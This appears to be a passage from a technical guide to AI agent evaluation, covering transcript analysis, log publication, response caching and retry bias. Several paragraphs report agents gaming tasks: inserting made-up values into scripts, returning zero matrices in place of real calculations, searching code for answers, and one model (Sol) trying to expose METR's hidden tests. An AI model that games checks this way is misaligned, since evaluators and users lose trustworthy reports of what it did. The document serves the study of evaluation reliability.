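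The team read the logs with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to search transcripts for behaviour the user describes. They gave it 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks, about a tenth of all the attempts. They began with simple questions about six subjects: instruction-following, tool use, obstacles in the environment, self-correction, checking of results and cheating. They then refined the questions, usually into decision trees, and GPT-5 applied them to each transcript. For AssistantBench, for example, GPT-5 checked whether the agent had failed at the same navigation step at least twice in a row without changing its approach.

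Docent found many cases of agents taking shortcuts. On CORE-Bench, OpenAI's o4-mini searched a paper's code for a chart's axis label instead of running the code and reading the chart. When a script kept failing, DeepSeek V3 edited it to insert made-up values. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, Gemini 2.0 Flash returned a matrix of zeros instead of calculating a set of physical quantities called Chern numbers. Test suites can't always distinguish such answers from real work, because they check the output and not how the agent produced it.

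In eight AssistantBench attempts, the agent came across the correct answer online, either in a research paper or in a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. In one of them, GPT-4.1 found an answer in a paper's summary, decided not to use it and went on with the task. Only the transcript shows whether an agent used an answer it found.

The most expensive fault the team found was in TAU-bench, a benchmark of airline customer service. The benchmark's official agent shows the model some solved examples before it starts. After spending $1,000 on the runs, the team found using Docent that these examples included tasks from the test itself. They had to discard all the results for this agent. Re-scoring couldn't have fixed the results, because the models had already seen the examples.

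The discarded transcripts were still useful for studying agent behaviour. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 charged a customer $2,010 on the wrong payment method when the budget was $1,000. In another, Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 instead of $100. The benchmark scores such attempts zero, the same as if the agent had done nothing, although the consequences for a real customer would be quite different.

### How accurate automated reading is

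Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of Docent's findings by hand. On AssistantBench, 87% of 49 flagged transcripts contained the instruction-following problem that Docent reported. On TAU-bench, the flag was correct for 94% of 36 transcripts on a similar question. On CORE-Bench, all 31 transcripts flagged for the agent checking its work did show this, though with a sample this small the true error rate could still be as high as about 9%.

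These figures are encouraging, but none of the three checks covered shortcuts, so the precision of Docent's cheating flags is unknown. The team also couldn't estimate how many cases Docent missed, because they read only flagged transcripts. They explain that false alarms are much easier to check than missed cases, since the transcripts are long and complex. The count of eight discovered answers is therefore best read as a minimum.

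The wording of a question can also skew the result. Docent reported an obstacle in the environment, such as a browser crash, in 56% of failed AssistantBench attempts and 2% of successful ones. Some of this difference, which makes obstacles look like a major cause of failure, comes from the wording of the question. The model is told to flag an attempt only if it ended without a final answer, and an attempt without an answer can hardly succeed. If a browser crashed and the agent recovered, the attempt wouldn't count.

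To estimate missed cases, a person has to read transcripts chosen at random, including ones the tool didn't flag. Ma and colleagues did this for a second judge, which checks whether the simulated user in each conversation behaved sensibly. The judge agreed with the human reader on 77 of 100 transcripts. But the reader found only 10 bad conversations, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed on 90. The second judge caught 4 of the 10 bad conversations and rejected 17 of the 90 good ones.

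Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, makes the weakness visible. It is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement that two readers would reach by chance if they passed and failed transcripts at the same rates. Here *p*ₒ is 0.77 and *p*ₑ is 0.732, so κ is only 0.14. By comparison, Ma and colleagues' main judge has a κ of 0.71. Cheating is also rare in many evaluations, so a tool that looks for it can show high raw agreement and still miss most cases.

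UK AISI's own tool, Inspect Scout, works directly with Inspect logs. Neither Scout nor Docent has a single error rate, because accuracy depends on the question, the model that answers it and the kind of transcript. An evaluator who bases a claim on automated reading has to measure the error rate for that question.

### What publication makes possible

Publishing transcripts lets people who didn't run an evaluation apply a corrected scorer, count cheating differently or ask a question the evaluator never considered. The TAU-bench fault shows why this is valuable. The examples came from the benchmark's official code, so anyone who used that agent would have had the same problem, and Kapoor and colleagues believe they wouldn't have noticed it without analysing the logs.

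Some leaderboards require transcripts. SWE-bench's, for instance, requires a reasoning trace for each task along with the agent's edits. Others can then check the traces for signs that an agent found the accepted fix instead of working it out, which the tests alone can't show.

Comparing transcripts from different sources takes extra work because harnesses store them differently. Kapoor and colleagues had to remove redundant logging calls from their own records before they could load them into Docent. Harbor's ATIF provides a common format for transcripts, and Every Eval Ever, a project of a research group called the EvalEval Coalition, provides one for scores from different harnesses and the settings used to produce them.

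### Risks of publication and how evaluators reduce them

Publishing transcripts can spoil a benchmark, because an Inspect log contains the task and the target answer, and a successful attempt adds a worked solution. If a company collects the logs for training, the test may end up in its next model's training data. Agents can also find a published log during an attempt, as they did with the copy of AssistantBench on Hugging Face. The harm is greatest when the answers are otherwise secret. The accepted fixes for a public benchmark such as SWE-bench are already online, so the transcripts add only examples of how to reach them.

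The HAL harness encrypts transcripts before uploading them, which keeps the plain text away from web scrapers, and includes a command that researchers can use to decrypt them. Encryption doesn't stop someone from decrypting a transcript and posting it elsewhere.

A transcript can also contain passwords, access keys and personal information, because it records whatever the tools print. HAL can run agents directly on the evaluator's machine, without a sandbox, to speed up development. If an agent in this mode lists the system's settings to debug a program, the output could include the evaluator's access keys. Agents that browse live websites may record names and messages from people who have nothing to do with the evaluation.

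Evaluators can redact such details, but it's easy to miss a copy because the same text may appear in an attempt's input, final conversation and events. Inspect's editing functions are unsuitable for redaction because they preserve the old values. If someone edits a score to remove an access key from its metadata, the key remains in the score history. A safer method is to make a separate copy for publication, search the whole file for each secret and cancel any key that may have leaked. Redaction also limits later checks, since a scorer can't grade removed text.

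Some transcripts are dangerous to publish. The transcript of a successful attempt at a computer-security task may contain a working attack. Transcripts of ordinary programming tasks can be dangerous too, as with Sol's attempts to expose METR's hidden tests. A full transcript of such an attempt would show other developers how the cheating worked, but it could also reveal the test and a way to defeat it.

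In these cases evaluators can restrict access. Inspect can write logs to private storage on Hugging Face or Amazon's servers, where only approved accounts can read them. Benchmark developers can also keep the test questions private and run submissions themselves. AssistantBench and GAIA, a benchmark of web research and reasoning, both have private test sets for their official leaderboards. Kapoor and colleagues used the public versions instead and hope to access the private ones through secure submission portals. A private set protects the answers, but outsiders must then rely on the benchmark's developers to audit the attempts.

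An agreement with the model's provider may limit what an evaluator can publish. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and had access to the model's raw reasoning, which ordinary customers can't see. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR understood this review to be a check for confidential information, and reports that it didn't change the post's conclusions or tone. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, though it considers the arrangement an excellent step forward.

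## Caching model responses

Saved transcripts are enough when only the scorer changes. An evaluator who fixes a bug in the harness or restarts a crashed run has to rerun the agent, and many of the model calls will be the same as before. A *response cache* saves each response and returns it when the harness makes the same request again. This saves money and can make a run repeat exactly, but a badly designed cache can also return an outdated response that doesn't match the current request, or reuse one response for several attempts that are then counted as separate.

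### How a response cache works

The cache sits between the scaffold and the model provider and handles each request in four steps:

1. It builds a key, a short string that identifies the request.
2. It looks for the key among the saved responses.
3. If the key is there (a *hit*), it returns the saved response, and the provider receives nothing.
4. If the key isn't there (a *miss*), it sends the request to the model, saves the response under the key and returns it.

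NVIDIA's *Caching* describes these steps for NeMo Evaluator, its evaluation software. NeMo writes the request as text with its fields in alphabetical order, then creates the key by applying SHA-256, a hash function that turns text of any length into a 64-character string. Without the sorting, the same settings in a different order would produce a different key. Any change to the request's content, even an extra space in the prompt, produces a new key.

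The scaffold treats a saved response like a new one. If someone reran the Django attempt with a full cache, the harness would still start a container, search for the Paginator class, edit the file and run the tests, but it would make no model calls.

In *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows*, Dai, Jia and colleagues (2025) measured the savings from caching on SpecFix, a program that uses a model to repair ambiguous programming problems. A first run on 100 problems cost $1.10. A second run from the cache cost nothing and gave the same results byte for byte. When they doubled the number of trial programs per problem from 20 to 40, the run cost $1.68 without the cache and $0.84 with it, because they paid only for the new programs.

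### What belongs in the key

The cache key should contain everything that could change the model's answer and nothing else. The cache returns an outdated answer if the key omits something that matters, and it never hits if the key includes something irrelevant that changes every time. Inspect once had the second problem. Its changelog, as copied by the software-security service Safety CLI, lists a fix that removed each message's internal identifier from the key because it had broken caching.

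UK AISI's *Caching* lists the parts of Inspect's current cache key. lmms-eval's *Response Cache* describes two caches for that harness, which evaluates models that work with images as well as text.

| Cache | What the key contains | Changes the key misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Model name and base URL, message history, epoch number, generation settings, tools | A new model version behind the same name |
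| NeMo Evaluator | SHA-256 hash of the request | A new model version behind the same name; a different server address; a new epoch |
| lmms-eval, newer cache | Benchmark name, task id, generation settings, a fingerprint of the benchmark's configuration | A new model version behind the same name; a corrected question or image under the same id |
| lmms-eval, older cache | Benchmark name and task id | All of the changes in the row above, plus an edited prompt or a new temperature |

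The id-based key in the older lmms-eval cache can mislead evaluators. Suppose an evaluator finds that the scorer can't parse long answers, adds "Reply with a single letter" to the prompt and runs the benchmark again. The task ids are the same, so the cache returns the old, long answers. The score doesn't change, and the evaluator may conclude that the instruction made no difference.

The newer cache adds a fingerprint to prevent this. lmms-eval lists editing a prompt function among the changes that produce a new key, but defines the fingerprint as a hash of the configuration file. Evaluators who build their prompts in separate code should therefore test whether editing that code causes a cache miss.

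Neither lmms-eval key includes the message history. This works when a benchmark makes one request per task, but an agent sends dozens of different requests for one task, which would all have the same id. The older cache also saves only the final message, so a run loaded from it has no tool calls to inspect.

### Misses that spread through an attempt

Inspect's cache key includes the message history, so a repeated agent run can reuse cached responses only until a tool output changes. Suppose an agent made 40 model calls on a task, and the evaluator runs it again the next day. The first 12 responses come from the cache. The agent then lists a directory in which one file has a later timestamp than before. This output becomes part of the message history, so request 13 has a new key and misses the cache. Requests 14 to 40 also miss because they contain the new timestamp, even if the model's answers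 don't change.

The cache supplies 30% of the responses here but saves much less than 30% of the cost, because requests grow as the conversation gets longer. If each turn adds one unit of text, the first 12 requests contain only 78 of the 820 units in all 40, so the evaluator still pays for about 90% of the input.

From call 13 onward the model responds live and may take a different route, so the new attempt is only a partial replay. Because it reuses the first 12 decisions, it isn't independent of the original attempt. If the agent had misunderstood the task by then, the new attempt starts with the same misunderstanding.

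Long attempts are especially likely to leave the cache. If each of *n* tool outputs has an independent chance *d* of differing, the whole attempt replays with probability

(1 − *d*)ⁿ

With a 2% chance of a difference and 50 outputs, this is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. With 200 outputs it is below 2%.

The differences tend to come from particular tools. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code from 71 failed attempts in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that an agent operates by writing code. They used fresh copies of AppWorld, with no model and no network connection. Only 42 attempts reproduced every printed output, database change and test count. In 25 of the other 29, the first difference was the expiry time of a login token. All 41 attempts with at most one login request replayed fully, compared with 1 of the 30 that had more. Long attempts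 also rarely replayed fully (4 of 24 with at least 20 interactions), but Liu and Lu can't separate the effect of length from that of repeated logins.

Most of these differences didn't affect the result. When Liu and Lu ran the rest of the recorded code in the 25 attempts, 24 ended with the same database changes and verdict as the original, and the other ran out of time. A response cache would have missed from the first new expiry time onward in all 25, because even a trivial change produces a different hash.

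Evaluators can prevent some misses by fixing the sandbox's clock and random seeds. When Liu and Lu reset AppWorld's random number generator before every interaction, 68 of the 71 attempts replayed fully. Designers can also build such controls into a benchmark. *StoreBench* (2026) describes a simulated online shop that draws random numbers from a separate stream for each purpose, so an extra action by the agent doesn't change later events elsewhere in the shop. The same sequence of actions reproduces the shop's ledger byte for byte, and an automatic test checks this for every published image.

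Another option is to remove timestamps from the text before computing the key. This gives more cache hits, but the saved response answered a different text. Liu and Lu caution that a live agent could react to the changed text. For example, an agent that reads a later expiry time might not log in again.

Evaluators also have to decide what the harness should do when a request has no match in the cache. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes two modes in ActiveGraph, a system that runs agents from a log of events. In permissive mode, ActiveGraph sends unmatched requests to the model, as Inspect and NeMo do. In strict mode, it compares the new run with the recorded one event by event and stops with an error at the first difference. Permissive mode suits an evaluator who wants to save money, but checking a recorded result requires strict mode, because otherwise a replay can become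 a new attempt without anyone noticing.

### False repeats across epochs

Evaluators run several epochs because an agent may fail a task once and solve it the next time. If the epochs share a cache, the later ones can repeat the responses from the first.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and the agent has an independent 50% chance of solving each one on every attempt. After one epoch, the standard error of the score is

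√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.050

or 5.0 percentage points. Five live epochs give 500 independent attempts and a standard error of 2.2 points. If the last four epochs come entirely from the cache, there are still only 100 observations, and the standard error is still 5.0 points. An evaluator who puts 500 into the formula will report a 95% margin of error of about ±4.4 points when the correct margin is ±9.8.

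The effect on other measures is even greater. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. For this agent, pass@5 is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, and pass^5 is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. With five copies of one attempt, both would come out at about 50%, so the agent would look much less capable over several tries, and much more reliable, than it is.

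Inspect prevents this by default by caching each epoch's responses separately. A rerun of five epochs returns five different sets of responses in the same order as before. Evaluators can turn this off with `per_epoch=False`, which is reasonable for debugging but not for measuring variation. NeMo's cache key has no epoch number, so identical requests in two epochs would get the same response.

By contrast, the newer lmms-eval cache only stores responses to requests at temperature zero, which it treats as deterministic. But both Django attempts ran at temperature zero and still diverged, so repeated runs from this cache would hide some of the live model's variation.

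False repeats can also occur within one attempt. Some scaffolds ask the model the same question several times and pick the best answer, or repeat a request when the first response is unusable. Inspect's cache key is the same for all of these requests, so the scaffold would keep getting the first response. This happens even on the first run with the cache on, and it can lower the score by making the agent's retries useless. Evaluators can keep such requests apart by adding a named scope to the key.

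Dai and colleagues address this problem with Mnimi, which saves a sequence of responses for each prompt. A programmer can choose *repeatable* access, which starts from the beginning of the sequence every time, or *independent* access, which moves on to the next unused response. SpecFix needs both, because it has to use the same trial programs whenever it scores the same problem description but get a new suggestion after a failed repair.

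*Cache Saver* (Potamitis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) also saves a list of responses for each prompt, and it groups requests into namespaces. It never returns the same saved response twice within a namespace, but different namespaces can share responses. If one experiment has used three responses to a prompt, a second experiment that needs four gets those three from the cache and requests one more from the model.

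Sharing responses can make a comparison between two agents more precise. With separate responses, two agents that each score about 50% on 100 tasks have a standard error of about 7.1 points on the difference between them. If shared responses make their verdicts correlate at 0.8, it falls to

√(2 × 0.25 × (1 − 0.8) / 100) = 0.032

or 3.2 points. The evaluator then has to compare the agents task by task, since the usual formula for independent scores no longer applies. The benefit is smaller for agents whose requests soon diverge, and two scaffolds with different system prompts share nothing at all. Potamitis and colleagues report average savings of about 25%, but they tested methods that repeat many prompts, such as searches through a tree of possible solutions.

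Parallel attempts are also a problem for caches that save lists of responses. If two attempts send the same request at once, the faster one gets the first response, and the other may be faster on the next run. Cache Saver sorts waiting requests by a fixed identifier before assigning responses, but this guarantees the same order only if all the requests fit in one batch. Inspect uses the epoch number to tie each response to its epoch, so the order in which epochs run doesn't matter.

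### Updates, expiry dates and saved errors

UK AISI points out that a model name such as `gpt-5.5` is often an alias, which the provider can later switch to a newer version. The name in the cache key stays the same, so the cache keeps returning the old version's responses. UK AISI recommends explicit version names such as `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`.

The problem is worse when only part of a run is cached. Suppose a run of 500 tasks crashes after 300, the provider updates the model, and the evaluator restarts the run using the cache. If the old version solves 50% of the tasks and the new one 60%, the result is 54%, which isn't the score of either version. If an attempt is only partly cached, a single conversation can even contain responses from both versions.

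Inspect keeps cached responses for one week by default, and evaluators can change or remove this limit. A shorter limit makes the cache less likely to return responses from an outdated model, but a longer one is better for anyone who wants to repeat the run months later. Even with the one-week limit, the cache can return outdated responses if the model is updated on the second day.

Expiry can also interrupt the replay of a saved attempt. The first response is the oldest, so it expires first. If a rerun starts after that, the model answers the first request live, and any change in the response's wording causes cache misses for all later requests, even if their saved responses are still valid.

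Evaluators may not notice this, because a run continues normally after a cache miss. UK AISI reports that until late October 2026, Inspect could apply the one-week limit to caches set never to expire if that setting came from a saved log or from an override for a group of evaluations. Evaluators can also delete expired responses from disk with the `prune` command, described in UK AISI's *inspect cache*. Inspect stores the cache and the logs in separate directories, so an evaluator who wants others to rerun an evaluation from saved responses has to share both.

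If a server briefly returns an error message instead of an answer and the cache saves it, every rerun will repeat the failure. The newer lmms-eval cache rejects missing and blank responses for this reason. NVIDIA's description of NeMo doesn't mention such a check.

Rejecting blank responses can inflate the score, because a blank response is sometimes the model's real answer. Suppose a model leaves 10 of 100 tasks blank. A rerun returns the other 90 answers from the cache and gives the model a second chance at these 10. If it solves 4 of them, the score rises by 4 points, although the model hasn't improved. A harness that reuses whole finished attempts and retries only the failures creates a similar bias.

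Refusals are real answers, so a cache should normally keep them. If an evaluator deletes refusals and reruns those tasks, the score will overstate how often the model agrees to do the work. The cache doesn't need to keep connection errors, because they contain no information about the model.

Readers can judge these effects only if the evaluator reports which responses came from the cache. NeMo marks each hit with a `cache_hit` flag, and ActiveGraph's log has a similar entry for every model call. A useful report would also give the dates of the original responses and state whether the epochs shared those responses. A run from a full cache appears to be free, so a leaderboard that compares agents by cost should use the price of the original calls.

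Cached responses can also give an agent extra time. If 12 responses originally took 20 seconds each and now arrive immediately, the agent gains four minutes. If total running time is limited, the agent might finish a task that it previously ran out of time to complete.

### Provider prompt caching

Model providers offer *prompt caching*, which reuses computation on the prompt, while the model still generates a new response each time. A model has to process the whole prompt before it can respond. If a new prompt starts with the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse its earlier work on that text and process only the rest. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, prompt caching can reduce input costs by up to 90% and the wait for the first token by up to 80%.

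Prompt caching benefits agents greatly because each request repeats the conversation so far. In *StoreBench*, even the shorter attempts used millions of input tokens, most of which came from the provider's prompt cache. The evaluation of about 750 attempts cost roughly $16,000. Prompt caching doesn't reduce the number of observations, because the model still generates a new response to every request.

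In UK AISI's example of an Inspect usage report, a conversation used 22 ordinary input tokens, 1,711 input tokens that the provider wrote to its cache, 11,442 that it read from the cache, and 509 output tokens. Anthropic charges roughly 25% more than the ordinary input price for cache writes and 90% less for cache reads. The input therefore cost about as much as 3,300 ordinary tokens instead of 13,175, a saving of about three quarters.

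A prompt cache is also more useful than a response cache when a prompt changes. In the example with the new timestamp, Inspect's response cache can't supply any responses from call 13 onward. The provider can still reuse its work on the text before the timestamp, if it processed that text recently enough. As the agent continues, the provider can also reuse its work on the growing conversation.

How long a cached prompt lasts depends on the provider. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that the lifetime starts when the request starts, so with a five-minute lifetime, a response that takes four minutes leaves about one minute to send the next request. If the agent spends longer than that running a test suite, the provider has to process the whole prompt again at a higher price. Two runs with the same number of tokens can therefore cost different amounts.

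Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)* states that the response is identical to the one the user would get without prompt caching. This is hard to check on single responses because the same request can get different answers anyway. UK AISI notes that only Anthropic lets users turn prompt caching off, so evaluators can compare average scores with and without it only for Anthropic's models.

### What a cached result proves

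If every response in a run comes from a cache whose key includes the message history, the model would have received exactly the same text at each step as it did the first time. This is good evidence that the scaffold and the visible tool outputs haven't changed. If the key is based on ids instead, a full set of hits is much weaker evidence, because the prompt could have changed completely without causing a miss.

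Even with the stricter key, the state of the sandbox may differ from the original run. In four of Liu and Lu's attempts, every printed output and the final verdict matched the original, but the databases didn't. A scorer that read the affected data could have returned a different verdict.

Saved responses are particularly useful for testing the code around a model. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that replays some steps of a recorded attempt and runs the others live with new code. A developer can then check whether a changed tool or safeguard would have prevented a recorded failure. In the paper's test on six failures, the faulty code failed and the corrected code passed every time. The benchmark is small and uses simulated models, so it shows little about how the method would work with long, real attempts.

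Replaying cached responses does not show that the model would give the same answers again. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes another recorder for agents, treats sending the same prompt a month later as a new experiment, since hosted models change. A cached run that scored 60% will score 60% on every full replay because the replay reuses the saved responses, even if live runs would range from 55% to 65%.

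Evaluators can measure that consistency by sending saved requests to the live model and comparing its choices with the recorded ones. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) proposes reporting the result as an action-match rate. Attempts can still differ greatly when this rate is high. If the model chose the recorded action 98% of the time, independently at each of 40 calls, only about 45% of attempts would match the recording at every call.

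## Reusing finished tasks and retrying failed ones

Even with a full response cache, a rerun has to start every container and repeat every tool call. If an attempt has already finished and has a score, the harness can copy its whole record into the new run instead. An evaluator can then continue a run that stopped halfway without repeating the first half. But the choice of which attempts to keep and which to repeat can change the score.

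### How an interrupted run continues

In Inspect, an eval set is a group of benchmarks and models that one command runs together. UK AISI's *Eval Sets* tells evaluators to give each eval set its own log directory, because the directory is the record of what has finished. When the evaluator issues the same command again, Inspect does the following:

1. It pairs each combination of benchmark, model and settings with an existing log in the directory.
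2. It looks in that log for finished attempts, which it identifies by task id and epoch number.
3. It copies those attempts into a new log and runs the rest.

If everything has finished, the command does nothing.

The pairing can fail when one function builds several benchmarks, for instance from different data files. Inspect distinguishes these benchmarks by the function's arguments, which it records only if the function has the `@task` decorator. The arguments should be ordinary values such as text and numbers, since custom objects are hard to save consistently.

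Evaluators can also extend an eval set by repeating the command with more models or epochs. Suppose two models have each attempted 500 tasks once. If the evaluator adds a third model and asks for three epochs, the total is 4,500 attempts, and Inspect has to run 3,500 of them.

It's best to decide on the number of epochs before seeing any scores. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, and the evaluator adds a second epoch only if the first score is below 50%. Low first scores are then averaged with a second result but high ones are not, so the reported score will be about 51% on average, even though every attempt was fair.

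For a single log, the evaluator can use `eval-retry`, which also reuses finished attempts. It writes a new log and leaves the old one in place. The options listed in UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry* let the evaluator change settings such as time-outs, the number of parallel attempts and how errors are handled, but not the model or its temperature.

Like re-scoring, a retry runs code named in the log, so UK AISI again warns users to retry only logs they trust. A retry also uses the model address and sandbox settings in the log, so a malicious log could send model requests to an attacker's server. Someone who wants to repeat a stranger's evaluation is safer starting a new run from code they have read.

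Other evaluation software works similarly. A code sample from LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, passes only the "unsuccessful" examples to a second call and adds the results to the original experiment. "Unsuccessful" must mean crashed here, because if it included wrong answers, the agent would get a second chance at the tasks it had failed.

### Task ids and shuffled datasets

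Inspect can reuse an attempt only if it can match the attempt to its task. A dataset can give each task an explicit id. Otherwise, Inspect numbers the tasks in order, so the matching works only if the order stays the same.

Suppose a run of 100 numbered tasks stops after 60, and the next launch shuffles the dataset into a new random order. Inspect finds results for numbers 1 to 60 and runs numbers 61 to 100, but these numbers now belong to different tasks. On average, 24 tasks will have two attempts and 24 will have none (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in both cases). The log still looks complete because it contains 100 results with 100 different ids.

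If the evaluator shuffles with Inspect's own `dataset.shuffle()`, Inspect logs a warning and reuses nothing. It can't detect shuffling done any other way. Until UK AISI fixed it in August 2026, Inspect's own function for loading datasets from Hugging Face could cause this problem. With automatic ids and an unseeded shuffle, it numbered the tasks after shuffling them, which "silently corrupted" retries. The fix changed the ids, so UK AISI advised against starting a run before the upgrade and retrying it afterwards.

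Since late September 2026, when a dataset has grown and its ids are stable, Inspect has kept the old attempts and run only the new tasks. If the dataset has shrunk, or has grown without stable ids, Inspect runs everything again.

A log can also look complete when it isn't. Inspect lets an operator end a benchmark early and keep the results so far. Until September 2026, a later launch treated such a log as finished, so the tasks still in the queue never ran.

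### Attempts lost in an interruption

An interruption destroys all work on unfinished attempts unless the harness has saved their state, so the loss depends on how many attempts run at once. Suppose each of 100 attempts takes two hours. If they all run together and the process stops after 1 hour 50 minutes, none has finished, and about 183 hours of agent work are lost. With ten running at a time, an interruption at the same point loses about 18 hours, but the whole run takes 20 hours instead of two, which leaves more time for something to go wrong.

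By default, the number of parallel attempts follows the number of connections to the model. According to UK AISI's *inspect eval-set*, the number of connections starts at 20 and can rise to 100 if the provider's rate limits allow. For agents, UK AISI suggests running more attempts than there are connections, because some attempts are always running tools instead of calling the model. This uses the connections fully but puts more work at risk of being lost.

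Finished attempts can be lost too. Inspect usually waits until ten have finished before it writes them to the log. If an ordinary error stops the run, Inspect writes the finished attempts before it exits, but it can't if the process ends suddenly, for example because the machine runs out of memory. For such cases, Inspect keeps a separate database on disk. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains that eval sets and `eval-retry` recover attempts from this database automatically, but that Inspect deletes it after three days. An evaluator who rents machines could lose it sooner, since the disk may disappear with the machine.

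### Reusing logs from other runs

An eval set reuses only the logs in its own directory. Inspect Flow, a companion package for managing large numbers of evaluations, can also reuse logs from other directories, other projects or colleagues. Meridian Labs' *Flow Store* describes a register that holds each log's location, the date it was added and a hash of the evaluation's configuration. Flow adds completed logs to the register by default, but searches it only if the evaluator turns on `--store-read`.

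If several logs have the right hash, Flow picks the one with the most finished attempts, or the most recent if there is a tie. It copies this log into the new run's directory, and Inspect runs whatever is missing. If the old log has 80 of 100 attempts, Inspect runs only the remaining 20.

The hash determines which evaluations Flow considers the same:

| | Details |
|---|---|
| Included in the hash | Benchmark name and arguments; model, solver and scorer; generation settings such as temperature and seed; message, token and time limits; approval and sandbox settings |
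| Deliberately left out | How many tasks to run; shuffling; retry settings; how many attempts run in parallel |
| Not mentioned by Meridian Labs | The code's commit; software versions; the dataset's contents; the model version behind an alias |

The last row describes the most dangerous case. If an evaluator edits the system prompt inside a solver without changing the solver's name or arguments, the hash may stay the same. Flow would then return attempts made with the old prompt. The benchmark's arguments are part of the hash, so one way to prevent this is to add a version number to them and raise it after every edit.

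Meridian Labs leaves out retry settings and the other settings in the second row because they don't change what the evaluator is testing. Retries can still change the score, though. If one colleague counted crashes as failures and another retried them ten times, Flow would treat their logs as interchangeable.

Evaluators can restrict reuse with a filter, a short function that accepts or rejects a log after reading its header. Meridian Labs' example accepts only successful runs with the tag "reviewed". A filter could also require a particular commit, since the header records it. But the header includes the score, so a filter can select favourable results. A team that reviews logs before adding them to a shared register can do the same. To avoid this, the team should set its criteria before anyone sees the scores.

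Flow normally skips logs marked as invalid, but it can still use one if it finds no valid match. It is therefore safer to remove invalid logs from the register or exclude them with a filter.

### How retries bias a score

Suppose half of all attempts would succeed if nothing crashed, but a fifth of the would-be failures crash before they finish. This could happen if agents that have lost their way tend to fill up the container's disk. Out of 100 attempts, 50 succeed, 40 fail and 10 crash. If the evaluator retries every crash until it completes, the reported score is

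0.5/(0.5 + 0.4) = 0.5/0.9 ≈ 56%

instead of 50%. The crashes have removed some failures, and the retries replace them with a mixture of successes and failures. One round of retries is enough for most of the effect, because 5 of the 10 crashed attempts succeed the second time.

More generally, let *p* be the success rate without crashes, *a* the chance that a would-be success crashes and *b* the chance that a would-be failure does. Retrying every crash until it completes gives

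*p*(1 − *a*)/[*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)]

which equals *p* only if *a* and *b* are the same (leaving aside rates of 0% and 100%). The bias can also go the other way. If good solutions need more memory than bad ones, and a fifth of the would-be successes crash, the score falls to 0.4/0.9, or 44%.

One crashed attempt stops the benchmark. In an eval set, Inspect then retries the unfinished part up to ten times by default.

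An evaluator can instead count crashes as failures or drop them from the total. The table compares the three methods in three situations where the success rate would be 50% without crashes.

| Which attempts crash | Count as failures | Drop | Retry until complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the would-be failures | 50% | 56% | 56% |
| A tenth of all attempts, at random | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| Two fifths of attempts at hard tasks, at random | 46% | 57.5% | 50% |

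The last row assumes 50 easy tasks with an 80% success rate and 50 hard tasks with a 20% success rate. Dropping the crashed tasks raises the score because most of them are hard. Retrying gives every task a completed attempt, which restores the even split between easy and hard tasks.

Counting crashes as failures is right when the agent causes them, because a user would also be left without a result. Inspect's `score_on_error` option instead runs the scorer on whatever the agent had produced before the crash, so an agent that had already corrected Django's Paginator could still pass the tests. The option takes effect only after any retries of the attempt, and an eval set that retries the benchmark will repeat the crashed attempts even though they have scores. An evaluator who wants the crashes to count therefore has to turn off both kinds of retry.

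Retrying a crashed run is right when the cause lies outside the agent and is equally likely to affect runs that would have succeeded and runs that would have failed, as with a brief network failure. Dropping crashed runs from the results also requires that crashes affect easy and hard tasks equally. The exception is a task that is broken for everyone, which is fair to drop as long as every model skips it. For example, UK AISI's version of MLE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, skips a competition on identifying whales because it is no longer available.

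In Inspect, an evaluator can drop crashed attempts without deciding to. Setting `fail_on_error=0.1` lets a run continue if up to 10% of attempts crash. Inspect doesn't score the crashed attempts, so the first example, with exactly 10 crashes in 100, would finish normally and report 56%.

The cause of a crash is often unclear, so the evaluator can report the lowest and highest possible scores. In the first example, the score is 50% if all ten crashed attempts count as failures and 60% if they all count as successes.

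### Slow, stuck and refused attempts

Even an outage unrelated to the agent can bias a score if attempts take different amounts of time. Suppose 100 attempts run at once, of which 50 would succeed after one hour and 50 would fail after three, because a struggling agent keeps trying. The power fails after two hours. The harness keeps the 50 successes and repeats the other 50 attempts, of which 25 now succeed. The final score is 75%, although the agent's true success rate is 50%.

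This is an extreme case, and the bias does not arise if attempts are slow only because their tasks are longer. The evaluator can avoid the bias by resuming the unfinished attempts from a saved state. Otherwise, the safest method is to discard the finished attempts too and restart the whole batch.

Attempts that hang cause a similar problem. UK AISI describes a loop in which a few attempts hang, someone kills the process, and the retry runs the same tasks until they hang again. If one of them eventually finishes, its score counts and the earlier hangs are left out of the results. The `--incomplete-action error` option ends the loop by recording these attempts as errors, but they then have no score, so dropping them introduces a different bias from retrying them. The `--incomplete-max` option limits how many attempts Inspect may close in this way, so that a provider outage can't turn most of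 a run into errors.

A time limit is usually better. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* explains that reaching a limit doesn't count as an error. Inspect can score the attempt like any other, which is what we want if the agent got stuck through its own choices.

By default, Inspect doesn't treat refusals as errors either, and it scores whatever the agent produced. But if the evaluator turns on `fail_on_refusal`, each refusal becomes an error that the harness may retry. With three retries, a model that refuses half the time, independently on each try, would finish without refusing about 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴), and the score would show almost no sign of the refusals.

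### Checking for bias

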